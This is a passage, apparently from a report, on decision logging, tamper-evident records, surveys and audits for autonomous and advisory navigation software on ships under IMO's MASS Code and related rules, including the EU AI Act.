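Paragraph 9.10 of IMO's MASS Code goes further than the recorder standard. A ship's systems should log data for analysing performance, failures and incidents, and keep it for at least 30 days. The log should have enough detail to restore "a complete record of the MASS operations", including remote operations and automated decisions where these apply. It must be possible to protect the data during an incident and retrieve it afterwards, and the flag State and accident investigators can ask for it.

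The paragraph also applies the SOLAS rules on voyage data recorders to every MASS. SOLAS normally requires cargo ships to carry a recorder only from 3,000 gross tonnage, but the Code applies from 500. Some smaller autonomous ships should therefore carry a recorder even though a conventional ship of the same size would not need one.

Under Chapter 18, which covers the shore side, a remote operations centre should keep the data it uses, produces, sends and receives in "reliable and tamper-proof storage". A centre can realistically provide storage that makes tampering difficult and leaves evidence of it, but no storage is literally tamper-proof, because somebody always has the keys or the password.

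Paragraph 9.10 lists no data fields. One company could log every track and rejected manoeuvre, while another logged only alarms and helm orders, and both could argue that their record was complete. An investigator comparing accidents on ten ships might find that no two logs are compatible. The 30-day minimum is also far shorter than the year between surveys.

The Code does not cover a conventional ship with a purely advisory system, so the owner decides whether to keep a decision log.

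### A minimum decision log

The table sets out a proposed minimum log, which no authority has adopted. The log is based on the Code's aims, the recorder standard and the problems already described with alarms, handovers and overrides. The last column fills it in for the crossing example, with invented times and software details. Here the officer turns 40 degrees to starboard, although the software recommended 30.

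| Field | What to store | Entry for the crossing example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Universal time (UTC) and the clock it came from | Alarm at 02:14:00, satellite time |
| Software | Version and settings | Version 4.2; alarm limits 0.5 miles and 12 minutes |
| Inputs and their quality | Sensors in use, faults and disagreements | Radar and AIS positions 80 metres apart; camera image too dark |
| Tracked ships | Position, course and speed of each | One ship at 3.6 miles, bearing 038°, course 270°, 10 knots; CPA 0.28 miles |
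| Recommendation | Manoeuvre and predicted result | 30° to starboard; CPA 0.96 miles |
| Alternatives | Other options and their results | Hold course: 0.28 miles; 10° to starboard: 0.15 miles; 30° to port: 1.65 miles, but crosses ahead |
| Display | What the screen showed, and when | Warning, recommended track and CPA at 02:14:01; no alternatives |
| Response | Accepted, changed, rejected or none | Changed to 40° to starboard, ordered at 02:15:00 |
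| Reason | The person's explanation and when they gave it | "Bigger turn, easier for the other ship to see", entered at 02:31 |
| Control | Who held control, and from where | Officer of the watch, on the bridge |
| Outcome | What the ships then did | Steady on new course at 02:16:00; passed astern at 1.07 miles at 02:23:26 |

With these entries, a reviewer can assess an override as well as count it. The software predicted a CPA of 0.96 miles, assuming the ship would turn at once. But the officer took a minute to decide, and the ship took another minute to settle on its new course. A 30-degree turn that took effect at 02:16 would have given a CPA of only 0.75 miles. The officer's larger turn made up for the delay, and the supplier could improve the program by allowing for decision and turning time.

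The "Display" field matters because a program often calculates more than it shows. If the officer had turned to port, the reviewer would need to know whether the screen had warned that this meant crossing ahead, since the program may have calculated this without displaying it.

The log should record "none" and "rejected" as separate responses. An officer who holds course after an alarm may disagree with the advice or may not have noticed it, and the ship's track looks the same in both cases. The log should show "rejected" only if the officer actively rejected the advice, such as by pressing a button, rather than just acknowledging the alarm.

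The log should store the software's tracks continuously, because a log that starts with each alarm would contain nothing about a ship the software missed. An investigator can compare the tracks with the radar picture from the voyage data recorder. A radar echo with no matching track points to a detection failure.

Continuous tracks need little space. If the software follows 40 vessels and stores 100 bytes for each of them every second:

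40 × 100 × 86,400 = 346 megabytes a day, or about 10 gigabytes in 30 days

Camera video is much larger. One camera recording at 5 megabits per second produces 54 gigabytes a day, or 1.6 terabytes in 30 days. A ship could keep all the tracks but only the video from around each alarm, plus some random samples to help reviewers find boats that the software missed.

If the software steers by itself, the "Response" field shows whether anyone intervened, and the "Control" field needs an entry for every step of a handover. A port can use the same layout for dispatch.

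*In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles* (Veitas and Delaere, 2018) proposed a similar idea for road transport, a dedicated recorder that would let somebody reconstruct the exact situation after an event or on demand. Reconstruction on demand is valuable at sea too, because a company can learn from encounters that ended safely.

### When to ask for the reason

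The officer's reason is the only field that no sensor can supply, and the worst time to ask for it is during the encounter. An officer who spends 20 seconds typing is not watching the sea while the two ships in the example come 185 metres closer.

The logging software can determine the response automatically from the helm, autopilot and engine data. An officer who wants to give a reason at the time can say it aloud, because the bridge microphones are already recording. The software should request a written reason only when the ships are moving apart and no other vessel is within the alarm limits, which in the example is some time after 02:23. The request should be a silent on-screen message, since another sound would add to the alarms on the bridge. If the officer is busy for the rest of the watch, the request can wait until the relief has taken over.

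A short list of common reasons makes answering quicker:

- already acting on this ship
- other traffic or shallow water
- agreed by radio with the other ship
- wanted a larger margin
- did not trust the data
- other, with space for a few words
- do not remember

An officer answering at 02:31 already knows that the ships passed safely, and may remember the decision as more deliberate than it was. The log should therefore store the times of both the decision and the answer. If the officer later corrects the answer, the correction should be added as a new entry, with the original left in place.

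If the software asks officers for reasons only when they refuse its advice, they can avoid paperwork by accepting it, which could increase automation bias. The software should also ask about a random sample of accepted recommendations, perhaps one in ten. The answers would show whether officers had checked the advice, but officers will soon stop answering candidly if the company punishes them for it.

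A dispatcher at a desk can usually give the reason immediately. In the earlier tug example, a dispatcher who changes the order of the two ships at 09:50 has time to write "draught 20 cm deeper, must start by 10:45" before the tugs move.

### How a hash chain reveals later edits

The owner, the supplier and the crew may all have something to lose from an unfavourable log, and at least one of them usually has access to the computer that holds it. A hash chain lets an outsider check whether anybody has edited the entries since the system wrote them.

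A hash function, H, turns any amount of data into a short value of fixed length. The same data always give the same value, but changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find different data that produce the same value. A chain includes the previous value in each new calculation:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ record(i))

Here record(i) is the new log entry, h(i−1) is the value after the previous entry, and ‖ means joining the two end to end. Each value therefore depends on every entry so far.

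As a toy example, let H multiply the previous value by 31, add the new record, and keep the remainder after division by 997. The chain starts from 5, and the records are three numbers from the crossing example.

| Record | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended turn, 30 degrees | 31 × 5 + 30 = 185 | 185 |
| Ordered turn, 40 degrees | 31 × 185 + 40 = 5,775 | 790 |
| CPA, 107 hundredths of a mile | 31 × 790 + 107 = 24,597 | 669 |

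Suppose somebody later changes the ordered turn from 40 to 30, to make it look as if the officer had followed the advice. The second value becomes 780 instead of 790. The third becomes 359 instead of 669, although nobody changed the third record.

The forger can recalculate every later value, so the altered log will look consistent to anyone who checks only the ship's copy. Detecting the change therefore requires a copy of a value that the forger cannot alter. If the ship sent the value 669 ashore at the time, an investigator who recalculates the chain from the altered log gets 359 and knows that something has changed. This toy function has only 997 possible results, so a forger could easily adjust the records until they gave 669 again. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, far too many for a forger to find a match this way.

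In practice the check has three steps:

1. The ship sends its latest value ashore at regular intervals, for example once a minute.
2. After an incident, the investigator obtains the log and recalculates the chain.
3. The investigator compares the results with the values held ashore.

If the 02:14 value matches and the 02:15 value does not, the first change is in the entries between those times. The investigator can't recover the original entry from the chain, so they still need a second copy of the data.

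The values take up almost no space. A SHA-256 value is 32 bytes, so storing one a minute takes 46 kilobytes a day. Longo and colleagues found that this kind of protection added negligible storage and a modest amount of computing, even for their very large radio recordings.

### What a hash chain misses

A valid chain shows that the entries have not changed since the system first linked them, but not that they were true or complete.

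| Problem | Does the chain reveal it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits, removes or reorders old entries | Yes, if a later value is ashore | A second copy, to recover the originals |
| Somebody rewrites entries before the next value goes ashore | No | More frequent copies |
| Somebody cuts off the end of the log | Only if a value from the missing part is ashore | Regular copies, and a check for late ones |
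| A false AIS position enters the log | No | Radar data, or the raw radio signals |
| The system never logs an event | No | An independent recorder |
| Somebody supplies a genuine log from another voyage | Yes, if the entries identify the ship and voyage | Ship and voyage numbers in every entry |

The end of a log needs special attention, because somebody is most likely to want to remove the last few minutes before a collision. If the satellite link failed at 02:05 and the ships collided at 02:26, anyone with access to the log could delete or rewrite the final 21 minutes without contradicting any value stored ashore. Automatically copying the log to the voyage data recorder's capsules would reduce that risk, because the capsules have their own protection against changes.

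The system should also write a short entry every few seconds, even when nothing is happening, so that an interruption in logging shows up as a gap. A log of alarms alone would look the same on a quiet night as on a night when the logger was off. A gap still needs an explanation, since a power failure and someone unplugging the logger can look the same in the record.

If the navigation program writes its own log, the log stops when the program crashes. A separate recorder with its own battery is better because it can keep storing the sensor data and helm orders after the program fails.

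### Signatures, time stamps and blockchains

A digital signature identifies the device that produced a value. The ship's recorder signs each value with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This prevents an outsider from passing off an invented log as the ship's, but a shipowner who controls the key may be able to rewrite the log and sign the new version.

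Longo and colleagues reduce that risk by keeping the key in a security chip, which releases it only while the recorder is running approved software. Their design assumes that nobody physically attacks the chip and that the recorder survives the accident. It also relies on an independent time-stamping service, which receives the recorder's latest value, signs it together with the time, and returns it. The signed reply proves that the value existed by that time.

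The reply can also fix the earliest time. If the recorder adds the 02:00 reply to its chain, it must have linked all the following entries after 02:00. If the next reply arrives at 02:10, the recorder linked the entries between the two replies before 02:10. Nobody can then write those entries a week later and claim they date from the night of the accident.

A blockchain divides the job of witness among several organisations. The shipowner, flag State, insurer and classification society, for example, could each hold a copy of the same chain of values and accept additions only by an agreed procedure, so that none of them could rewrite it alone. This makes most sense when the parties can't agree on a single witness to trust.

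| | Signed chain with outside copies | Shared blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Who can expose an edit | Anyone with an outside copy | Every organisation that holds the chain |
| Main weakness | The owner and the witnesses may collude | Enough of the members may collude |
| Running it | One recorder and one or two witnesses | Common software, rules and membership |
| Works during a link failure | Logs on board, sends values later | Logs on board, sends values later |
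| False or missing entries | Does not detect them | Does not detect them |

For one ship, a signed chain with copies held by two independent bodies, such as the flag State and a time-stamping service, gives nearly the same protection as a blockchain and is easier to maintain. A blockchain is easier to justify in port dispatch, where the port, pilots, tug companies and terminals may later disagree about which version of the schedule each had accepted. However, a port authority that everyone trusts could keep a signed list at lower cost. Whichever method a company chooses, only the hash values should leave its control automatically. Data on a blockchain is hard to erase, so crew names and bridge conversations are poorly suited to it.

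### Clocks and logs that disagree

An ordinary quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million drifts 1.7 seconds a day, or 52 seconds a month. In the crossing example, the ships come 480 metres closer in 52 seconds. A clock error that large could make an officer who turned before the alarm appear to have turned after it.

The voyage data recorder takes UTC from outside the ship and uses an internal clock when it loses that source. IMO wants the recording to show which source was in use. A decision log should do the same and should also store a counter that only increases. If the clock jumps when the satellite signal returns, the counter preserves the order of events. The system should record the size of the jump and leave earlier timestamps unchanged.

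The outside source is usually the satellite receiver, which also supplies the position, so spoofing can corrupt both the time and the position in the log. ABS's *Brief* (2026) reports that an IMO sub-committee finished draft standards in June 2026 for backup receivers that get position and time from shore transmitters. The equipment will be voluntary. Until a ship has it, time stamps from a service ashore are a useful check on the logged time.

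Two logs can also appear to contradict each other because their clocks differ. Suppose a remote operations centre logs a helm order as sent at 02:15:39.7, but the ship logs its arrival at 02:15:10.0, about half a minute earlier. An exchange of test messages can reveal the difference between the clocks. The ship sends a message at t₁, and the centre receives it at t₂. The centre replies at t₃, and the ship receives the reply at t₄. The ship's clock gives t₁ and t₄, and the centre's clock gives t₂ and t₃.

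Clock difference = [(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)] / 2

Travel time there and back = (t₄ − t₁) − (t₃ − t₂)

If the four times, in seconds after 02:14, are 0.0, 30.3, 30.5 and 0.8, then:

Clock difference = [30.3 + 29.7] / 2 = 30.0 seconds

Travel time there and back = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 seconds

The centre's clock is 30 seconds ahead. By the ship's clock, the order left at 02:15:09.7 and arrived 0.3 seconds later, so the logs agree. The formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions, but the error can't exceed half the round-trip time, which is 0.3 seconds here. Both sides should run this exchange regularly and log the results, because investigators can't go back and measure what the clock difference was at the time of an accident.

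Some differences between the logs remain after the correction. The centre's log may show that an operator accepted control, while the ship's log contains no acceptance because the link broke. Numbering each handover lets an investigator match the two logs step by step. If the ship's log contains an offer numbered 17 but no acceptance with that number, the ship's software should have kept control, and the investigator can check whether it did.

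A company should keep both versions when logs conflict. Merging them into one file would remove the evidence that the two sides had different information, and that difference may have caused the accident.

### Limited bandwidth, cyberattacks and recorder faults

A ship at sea cannot send everything ashore. One day's video from a single 5-megabit camera would take five days to send over a 1-megabit satellite link. A company can apply the IMO rule on sending the most important data first to the log as well. Control messages and alarms come before any logging. After them, a sensible order is:

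1. hash values and handover entries
2. decision entries for alarms and overrides
3. tracks
4. video and raw sensor data, which can usually wait for a port connection

If the ship sinks before reaching port, the hash values ashore can verify only the data that survive. The protected capsules should therefore hold the decision entries and tracks for at least the last 48 hours, the same period that the voyage data recorder covers.

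Malware can damage a log even when the log is not the target. *Vessels Cybersecurity* (2020) cites a ship, designed to sail without paper charts, that spent days in port after malware blocked its electronic chart system. A similar attack could encrypt or erase a decision log on the same network. A hash chain would reveal the damage but would not restore the data. The log therefore needs a copy on another network and a one-way connection from the navigation system to the recorder. The one-way connection also keeps an attacker who gets into the recorder from reaching the steering.

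The copies ashore need the same care. An attacker inside a remote operations centre could alter the centre's log and its stored hash values together, which is a good reason for an outside body to hold a second set. The Code also calls for the ship and the centre to accept data only from authenticated sources, but that does not stop an attacker who has taken over a genuine workstation.

Most failures will have more ordinary causes, such as a full disk, a loose cable or a software update that switches logging off. The voyage data recorder sounds an alarm if it finds an error it cannot correct, and its standard provides for testing at any time. A decision log should have both features. The test should include retrieving the record of a complete encounter and reading it on an ordinary computer, because a file that only the supplier can open may be useless if the supplier goes out of business.

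If the log fails, collision warnings should continue, because losing them would make the ship less safe. But software that steers should finish any manoeuvre in progress and alert the operator, and the company should decide in advance how long the software may keep steering without a log. Singapore's rule on reporting and repairing voyage data recorders is a reasonable model.

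## Who approves the system and audits its records

The flag State decides whether an autonomous ship may enter service, and surveyors check about once a year that it still meets the conditions. A classification society often does this work on the flag State's behalf, and the shipping company audits itself between surveys. When software only advises a ship's crew, often nobody outside the company has to approve it.

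### From concept to certificate

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) lays out five approval steps. Suppose a company wants a cargo ship to avoid traffic by itself in open water, with a shore centre that takes over when the software requests it.

| Step | What the company provides | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design | Concept of operations, first risk assessment, list of requirements to meet | The flag State agrees what the ship has to prove |
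| Design approval | Full risk assessment, task allocation, list of departures from existing rules, test plan | The flag State approves the design and the plan |
| Testing | Test procedures and reports | The ship may sail on a provisional certificate |
| Final approval | Final documents and the case that the ship is safe enough | Initial survey, then the full certificate |
| Operation | New documents if the approved concept changes | Regular surveys |

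The steps can overlap, and a flag State may accept a different process.

The concept of operations describes what the ship does by itself, where and in what conditions it does so, and who supervises it. IMO's model for the document suggests limits on wind, visibility and traffic, such as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. A numerical limit is easier to audit than a phrase like "moderate traffic". If the limit is ten ships, a surveyor can count the logged tracks and see whether the software kept running with more.

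The risk assessment has to cover both single failures and events that affect several systems at once. Losing satellite signals, for example, can take away both the ship's position and its clock. The Code calls for independent layers of protection, with more layers where the risk is higher.

The task allocation summary describes how work is divided between people and software in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. It should let the flag State judge how much work each operator will have. In the earlier handover example, an operator busy with another ship needed 6.5 minutes instead of 4. A company that assumes the shorter time should have to show in its tests that operators can meet it under the workload described in the summary.

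IMO wants the ship to be as safe as a conventional one but gives no accident or error rate for conventional ships. The company and the flag State therefore agree on the criteria for each project. That is sensible while designs differ so much, but two flag States could ask for very different amounts of evidence for the same ship.

The test plan should include wrong and unexpected inputs, system faults and fallback states. The company may test some systems in simulation, but this should not replace full-scale trials. The flag State can issue provisional certificates for a stated period and area once the individual systems have passed their tests and it has accepted any simulation results. The ship can then operate while the full-scale trials continue, with extra protection such as a mode of operation different from the final design.

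The full certificate comes with a record of the ship's functions, limits, fallback states and approved remote operations centres. If the ship changes flag, the certificate lapses, and the new flag State must be satisfied that the ship meets the requirements before issuing another. A company that expects to sell the ship should therefore keep the original test data.

A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. IACS, the association of the main classification societies, pointed out in *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026) that one workstation might connect to several ships, and asked IMO to allow for this in the certificate form. The adopted form still has space for only one ship's details. A centre that operates ten ships will therefore hold ten certificates, none of which has to show its operators' total workload. Surveyors should look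 for that in the centre's overall watchkeeping plan.

If a flag State withdraws a centre's certificate, it should review the other certificates it has issued for the same centre. But the centre may also operate ships from other countries, and the Code does not require anyone to warn those countries' authorities.

### Surveys and the 30-day log

A ship's certificate is normally valid for up to five years, with annual surveys, a more thorough intermediate survey and a renewal survey at the end. Under the Code, the ship's annual and intermediate surveys should include its operational records, where appropriate. The corresponding paragraph for remote operations centres mentions inspection and testing but not records, although an operator's response to a call for help may be logged only at the centre. A flag State can address this omission by asking surveyors to read the ship's and the centre's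 logs for the same voyage.

The surveyor may have few records to review, because the ship has to keep its log for only 30 days. If surveys are a year apart, those 30 days are 8% of the time between them. International rules allow an annual survey up to three months before or after its due date, so two surveys can be 18 months apart, which lowers the share to about 5%. The company also knows roughly when the surveyor is coming.

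Rare events are especially likely to have gone. Suppose that the software called for an operator too late three times in a year, on random dates. The chance that none of the three is still in the log is:

(335/365)³ = 77%

Keeping records for thirty days is usually enough after an accident, when the crew can lock the data, but it is too short for a surveyor checking whether the system has become less reliable since last year.

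Earlier drafts of the Code had a separate rule on navigation records. One version, which governments had not yet agreed on, would have required uncrewed ships to store navigation records and daily reports automatically, on board and ashore. Spain and the United Arab Emirates' *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026) proposed deleting the rule because the general paragraph on data logging already covered it. The adopted navigation chapter has no such rule. SOLAS still requires ships on international voyages to record important navigational events, usually in the deck logbook. A surveyor may therefore find a logbook entry about a close pass but no data to explain it.

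The simplest remedy is to keep more data for longer. The Code sets a minimum of 30 days, and a flag State can attach conditions to its approval, so it could require a longer period without waiting for IMO. Storage is not an obstacle for most of the data. Eighteen months of the continuous tracks described earlier would need about 190 gigabytes, and 300 video clips of 20 minutes each would add 225 gigabytes.

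The ship could keep video clips and full decision entries for these events until after the next annual survey:

- a fallback state, a failed handover or a lost connection
- an override, or an alarm that nobody answered
- a pass closer than the agreed distance
- a gap in the log or a change of software
- a random sample of ordinary encounters

Besides helping reviewers find vessels that the software missed, the random sample gives the surveyor something to compare the incidents with.

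Longer storage gives opponents in a lawsuit more to search through, which companies may object to, but the same data can show that a crew acted properly. Seafarers' privacy is a more serious concern, and it is a reason to keep tracks and system data for 18 months but not bridge conversations.

### When an update outdates the evidence

A certificate describes the ship that the surveyors tested. If the supplier then changes the software, some of the test results may no longer apply. The Code has three separate provisions for this:

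- The company should re-evaluate the concept of operations after any change of hardware, software, operation or management.
- If the concept changes, the company should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment.
- After a major modification, surveyors should carry out an additional survey.

The Code's examples of major modifications include software updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of a system. An update can leave all three unaffected and still change how the ship behaves. Suppose a new version treats another ship as head-on when it is within 15 degrees of the bow instead of 5. The ship may then turn to starboard where it used to hold its course, as in the earlier comparison of two such programs. The tests of such encounters are then out of date. The list of examples is not exhaustive, so a flag State can ask for a survey, but a supplier could reasonably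 conclude that none was due.

Frequent updates also leave less evidence about each version. The container ship that Fraunhofer studied had 305 COLREG encounters in a year. If one version of the software handled all 305 without a failure, the company could be 95% confident that the version fails in less than about 1% of such encounters. With a new version every month, each would handle only about 25 encounters, and even with no failures the company could only be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 11%. Ten sister ships running the same version would together have enough encounters each month to lower that limit to about 1%, so suppliers have good reason to pool results and release fewer versions.

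After an update, a supplier can keep some of the earlier test evidence by replaying recorded encounters through the new version. If the new version gives a different recommendation in 60 of 2,000 encounters, navigators can review those 60 instead of repeating every test. This works best when the supplier has changed a known rule. Retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour in any situation, so the supplier should then replay every recorded encounter. Replay cannot show how other ships would have reacted to a different turn, because the recording contains only what they did at the time.

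Version control should allow an auditor to establish which software was running at any moment and what evidence supported it. For each version, the company should be able to produce:

- the version number, the settings and a hash of the installed files
- the supplier's list of changes, including any new training data
- who approved and installed it, and when, on the ship and ashore
- which tests the supplier repeated and which results it carried over
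- who decided whether the change needed a new survey, and why
- the previous version, in case the crew has to go back to it

IACS asked IMO to include the certified software version in the records for both the ship and the centre, and to number versions so that it is clear when a new survey is due. The adopted forms have no dedicated field for either, and the version number on them is that of the document itself. Until IMO changes the forms, a flag State could have the software version written into the table of key systems, so that the auditor can compare the version on the certificate with the one in the decision log.

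### The company's own audits

A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for running its ships safely. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code makes one compulsory for most ships on international voyages. It also requires internal audits at least every 12 months, where practicable by people who don't work in the area they audit. The flag State or a classification society then checks the system.

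The MASS Code extends this system to software and remote operations. The company should have procedures for each mode of operation, fallback actions, cyber risks and emergencies that people in different places must handle together. It should also check that the procedures work. If a separate company runs the remote operations centre, that company may have its own safety management system and certificates, but the documents should show how the two systems work together.

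An audit of paperwork could miss most of the problems described so far. Kairit's company had a safety management system, but the ship still sailed with its watch alarm off. An auditor who asks whether there is a procedure for overrides will usually be told that there is. The auditor would learn more by picking one encounter and following it from start to finish.

The auditor could choose five dates at random, obtain AIS tracks for them from a shore provider, and find the closest passes. The auditor would then look for each pass in the ship's decision log, see what the software recommended and how the officer responded, and ask whether anyone reviewed the pass. Starting with outside data can reveal passes that are missing from the log. If a review led to a new alarm limit, the auditor should also check that every sister ship has it.

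The company can copy its own data every month, so the 30-day minimum need not prevent an internal audit. The company can also audit advisory systems, which no MASS surveyor will inspect.

### What the classification societies add

A ship that meets a classification society's rules for autonomous functions gets a notation, a code in the society's register that describes the ship's features.

DNV introduced its notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships in January 2025. They distinguish remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy, and indicate whether control is on board, ashore or shared. ABS has separate notations for autonomous functions and remote control, with codes for the function, the degree of supervision and the operator's location. Like the MASS Code, both societies classify functions rather than whole ships. DNV's list starts at a lower level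 of automation because it includes decision support, which leaves the action to a person.

The notations in either register show whether a person supervises the navigation, but not whether the ship logs rejected manoeuvres or how long it keeps those logs. To find that out, a buyer or insurer has to ask for the approved documents.

The two societies share some minimum rules because both belong to IACS. Its requirement E27, on cyber resilience, says onboard computer systems must log security events such as logins, configuration changes and lost communications. These logs can show who changed an alarm limit, but not why the software recommended a turn. Requirement E22, on computer-based systems, covers how software changes are managed and sorts systems by how quickly a failure could become dangerous. It excludes navigation systems that SOLAS already regulates, so an owner can't assume that it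 covers every program on the bridge.

Owners pay the classification societies and can move to a competitor, which gives the societies a reason to be lenient. But the societies have reputations to protect, and flag States can withdraw their authority. A flag State that delegates MASS surveys should still repeat a few of them itself, including the inspection of the logs.

### Advisory systems on crewed ships

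SOLAS requires type approval for the navigation equipment that a ship must carry, which means that an authority or an approved body has tested the model against a standard. Such a standard covers a radar's tracking function and collision alarm, but IMO has no performance standard for a camera system that recognises boats and recommends a turn. If the owner buys such a system as an extra, international rules generally don't require anyone to test how many boats it misses.

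Some checks apply indirectly. The product should not interfere with approved equipment, and the company's safety management system should cover its use. A supplier can also pay for a voluntary assessment, as when Lloyd's Register observed Orca AI's cameras on a voyage. Its value depends on what the assessor tested, so an owner should ask how many vessels the system missed as well as asking for the certificate.

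SOLAS also requires a yearly performance test of the voyage data recorder to check that the recorder and its sensors work. The test does not include a review of the crew's decisions, and it need not cover an advisory product's own log.

A full approval process for every advisory program would be excessive while an officer keeps a proper lookout, but experiments with machine advice give reason to doubt that officers always catch mistakes in the advice. A short IMO standard for detection tests, alarm priorities and logging would let owners compare products without treating each one as an autonomous ship.

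### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand, override and stop them, and that the supplier help users stay aware of automation bias. Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

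Little of this applies directly to equipment on ships. The Act lists the Marine Equipment Directive, the EU's approval law for such equipment, in a group of product laws called Section B, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, keeps it there. For high-risk systems in Section B products, only the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing and some of the final provisions apply in full. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes to the Act's original wording.

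The logging and oversight duties may still apply indirectly. The current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 105* (2026) requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts specifications and testing standards for marine equipment. Those requirements include logging (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14). The six-month rule is in a different section of the Act, which Article 105 does not mention. A future EU standard could therefore require automatic logs but leave the MASS Code's 30 days unchanged.

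"Take into account" is also weaker than "apply", and Article 105 sets no deadline. The European Union expects the product laws to include the requirements "in due course". Meanwhile, governments that have notified the Commission of their national rules may let suppliers test high-risk marine systems in real conditions under those rules.

The amendments also changed the definition of a safety component, which decides whether many products are high-risk. A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The preamble excludes systems meant only for user assistance, efficiency or convenience, so software that plans a route to save fuel probably falls outside the definition. A collision warning looks like a safety component even if the supplier markets it as an "assistant".

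The warning system is high-risk only if it is also part of a product, or is itself a product, that the directive covers and that needs third-party assessment. Collision-warning software inside an approved radar could meet this test, but a separate camera system that no convention requires probably would not.

Port traffic systems mostly fall outside the Act's high-risk rules too. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic but doesn't mention sea traffic, and a shore centre's software is not equipment on board a ship. A program that warns a traffic operator of a collision is therefore unlikely to be high-risk, although a comparable program for managing road traffic could be. The port still has a general duty to support its staff's understanding of AI, but the 2026 amendments removed any need to guarantee a specific level.

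The Act could regulate software that evaluates workers more directly than software that steers ships, because evaluating workers is on its list of high-risk uses. A system may be high-risk if a port uses it to assign jobs to pilots based on their individual behaviour, or if a shipping company uses it to score officers from bridge data. The full duties would then apply, including logs, human oversight and a duty to inform the workers beforehand.

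The amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. This gives suppliers of older systems a reason to avoid large updates, including some that would make the systems safer.

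### National rules in Japan and the UK

Japan's two inspections, which Genbu and the ferry Olympia Dream Seto passed, resemble the Code's provisional and full certificates. In both systems, people stay closely involved until the ship has been proven in service. The main difference is that Japan's standards also apply to the domestic and passenger ships that the Code excludes.

The UK began by regulating small craft. Its Workboat Code covers craft under 24 metres, and the third edition, from December 2023, has an annex on remotely operated unmanned vessels. National regulations make the code binding. An operator of a small survey craft like X18 must therefore follow it, while the international code for large autonomous cargo ships is voluntary. Neither code would cover a 40-metre uncrewed vessel of 400 gross tonnage. The UK maritime authority can deal with such cases one at a time through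 a separate certification process for innovative vessels.

The British approach provides rules for craft already at sea, while the Japanese approach gives the public more assurance about a ferry with hundreds of passengers. A foreign port can learn little about a ship's logs from either country's certificate. To compare ships across countries during IMO's experience-building phase, governments will need to agree on common log fields as well as a reporting form.

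### Should companies review bridge data routinely?

Accidents are too rare for a company to learn much about its software from them. The ship in the Fraunhofer study had two near misses in a year, so a fleet of 50 similar ships might have about 100 a year but could go years without a collision. A company that reviews only accidents will miss nearly all the times a warning came late or an officer accepted a bad recommendation. By reviewing records regularly, the company can also find good decisions, such as the larger turn in the earlier decision log, and give the crew evidence in their favour if another ship blames them.

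Seafarers have strong reasons to be wary of audit records. They live where they work, and the bridge microphones pick up private conversations during long night watches. A manager could use the data to find grounds for dismissal or to rank officers by how often they disagree with the software. An officer who expects this will go along with the software to stay out of trouble, and may stop reporting mistakes.

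Prosecution is another risk, as the case of NCL Salten's officer shows. In many countries police can seize recordings and logs, so an honest note such as "did not trust the data" could become evidence against the person who wrote it, and the company cannot promise that person immunity from prosecution.

Unions and investigators have already won some protection for seafarers after accidents. In 2006, IMO and the International Labour Organization adopted fair-treatment guidelines drafted by a joint group of governments, shipowners and seafarers' representatives. The guidelines call for access to legal advice and interpreters, protection against self-incrimination, and detention that lasts no longer than necessary. IMO's Casualty Investigation Code separates safety investigations from those that assign blame. It also recommends that States keep witness statements and voyage recorder data from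 safety investigations out of criminal, civil and disciplinary proceedings, unless disclosure would better serve the public interest.

The guidelines are not binding. The recommendation on confidentiality covers only the investigator's records, so it does not stop the police from obtaining the original recording from the ship. Neither text deals with a company that reviews ordinary voyages or a supplier that stores the decision log on its own servers.

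Aviation offers a model for routine review. Airlines analyse flight data from everyday flights, and under many agreements with pilots' unions only a trusted "gatekeeper" can identify the crew. In the United States, the regulator may not use data from an approved programme to penalise pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A shipping company could adopt similar terms:

- Reviewers use tracks, alarms and helm orders, and leave bridge audio for accidents and serious incidents.
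- A person whom both the company and the union accept holds the names and contacts the officer if necessary.
- The company does not discipline anyone for honest mistakes found in a review, but may act on deliberate or reckless conduct.
- Officers can see the data about themselves and add an explanation.
- The system records everyone who opens the data, and deletes it on a fixed date.

Records are harder to anonymize at sea than in a large airline. If a ship has three watchkeepers, anyone who knows its watch schedule can tell who was on duty at 02:14. The gatekeeper should therefore combine cases from several ships and remove the exact time and place before managers see them. The original records stay in the protected log for surveyors and investigators.

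EU data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in force, also requires a clear purpose for storing personal data and a limit on how long a company keeps it. A purpose such as "improving performance" could justify keeping almost anything, while "checking the system at the next annual survey" is specific and has an end date.

With these limits, routine review is worth doing, because without it the company would learn mainly from collisions. The company should agree on the terms with the crew before it switches the system on. It should also review the software's mistakes as regularly as the officers' and share the results with the crew. If reviews always lead to advice for the officer and never to a change in an alarm limit, the crew will reasonably conclude that the purpose is surveillance.

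## Who answers when a recommendation is followed, overridden or missed

Software has no legal personality, so a person or a company must answer for its recommendations after an accident. Under existing maritime law, that party is usually the master or the shipowner. Governments wrote that law for ships on which people made all the decisions, and courts have had little chance to apply it to advice from software.

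### The master's duties and authority

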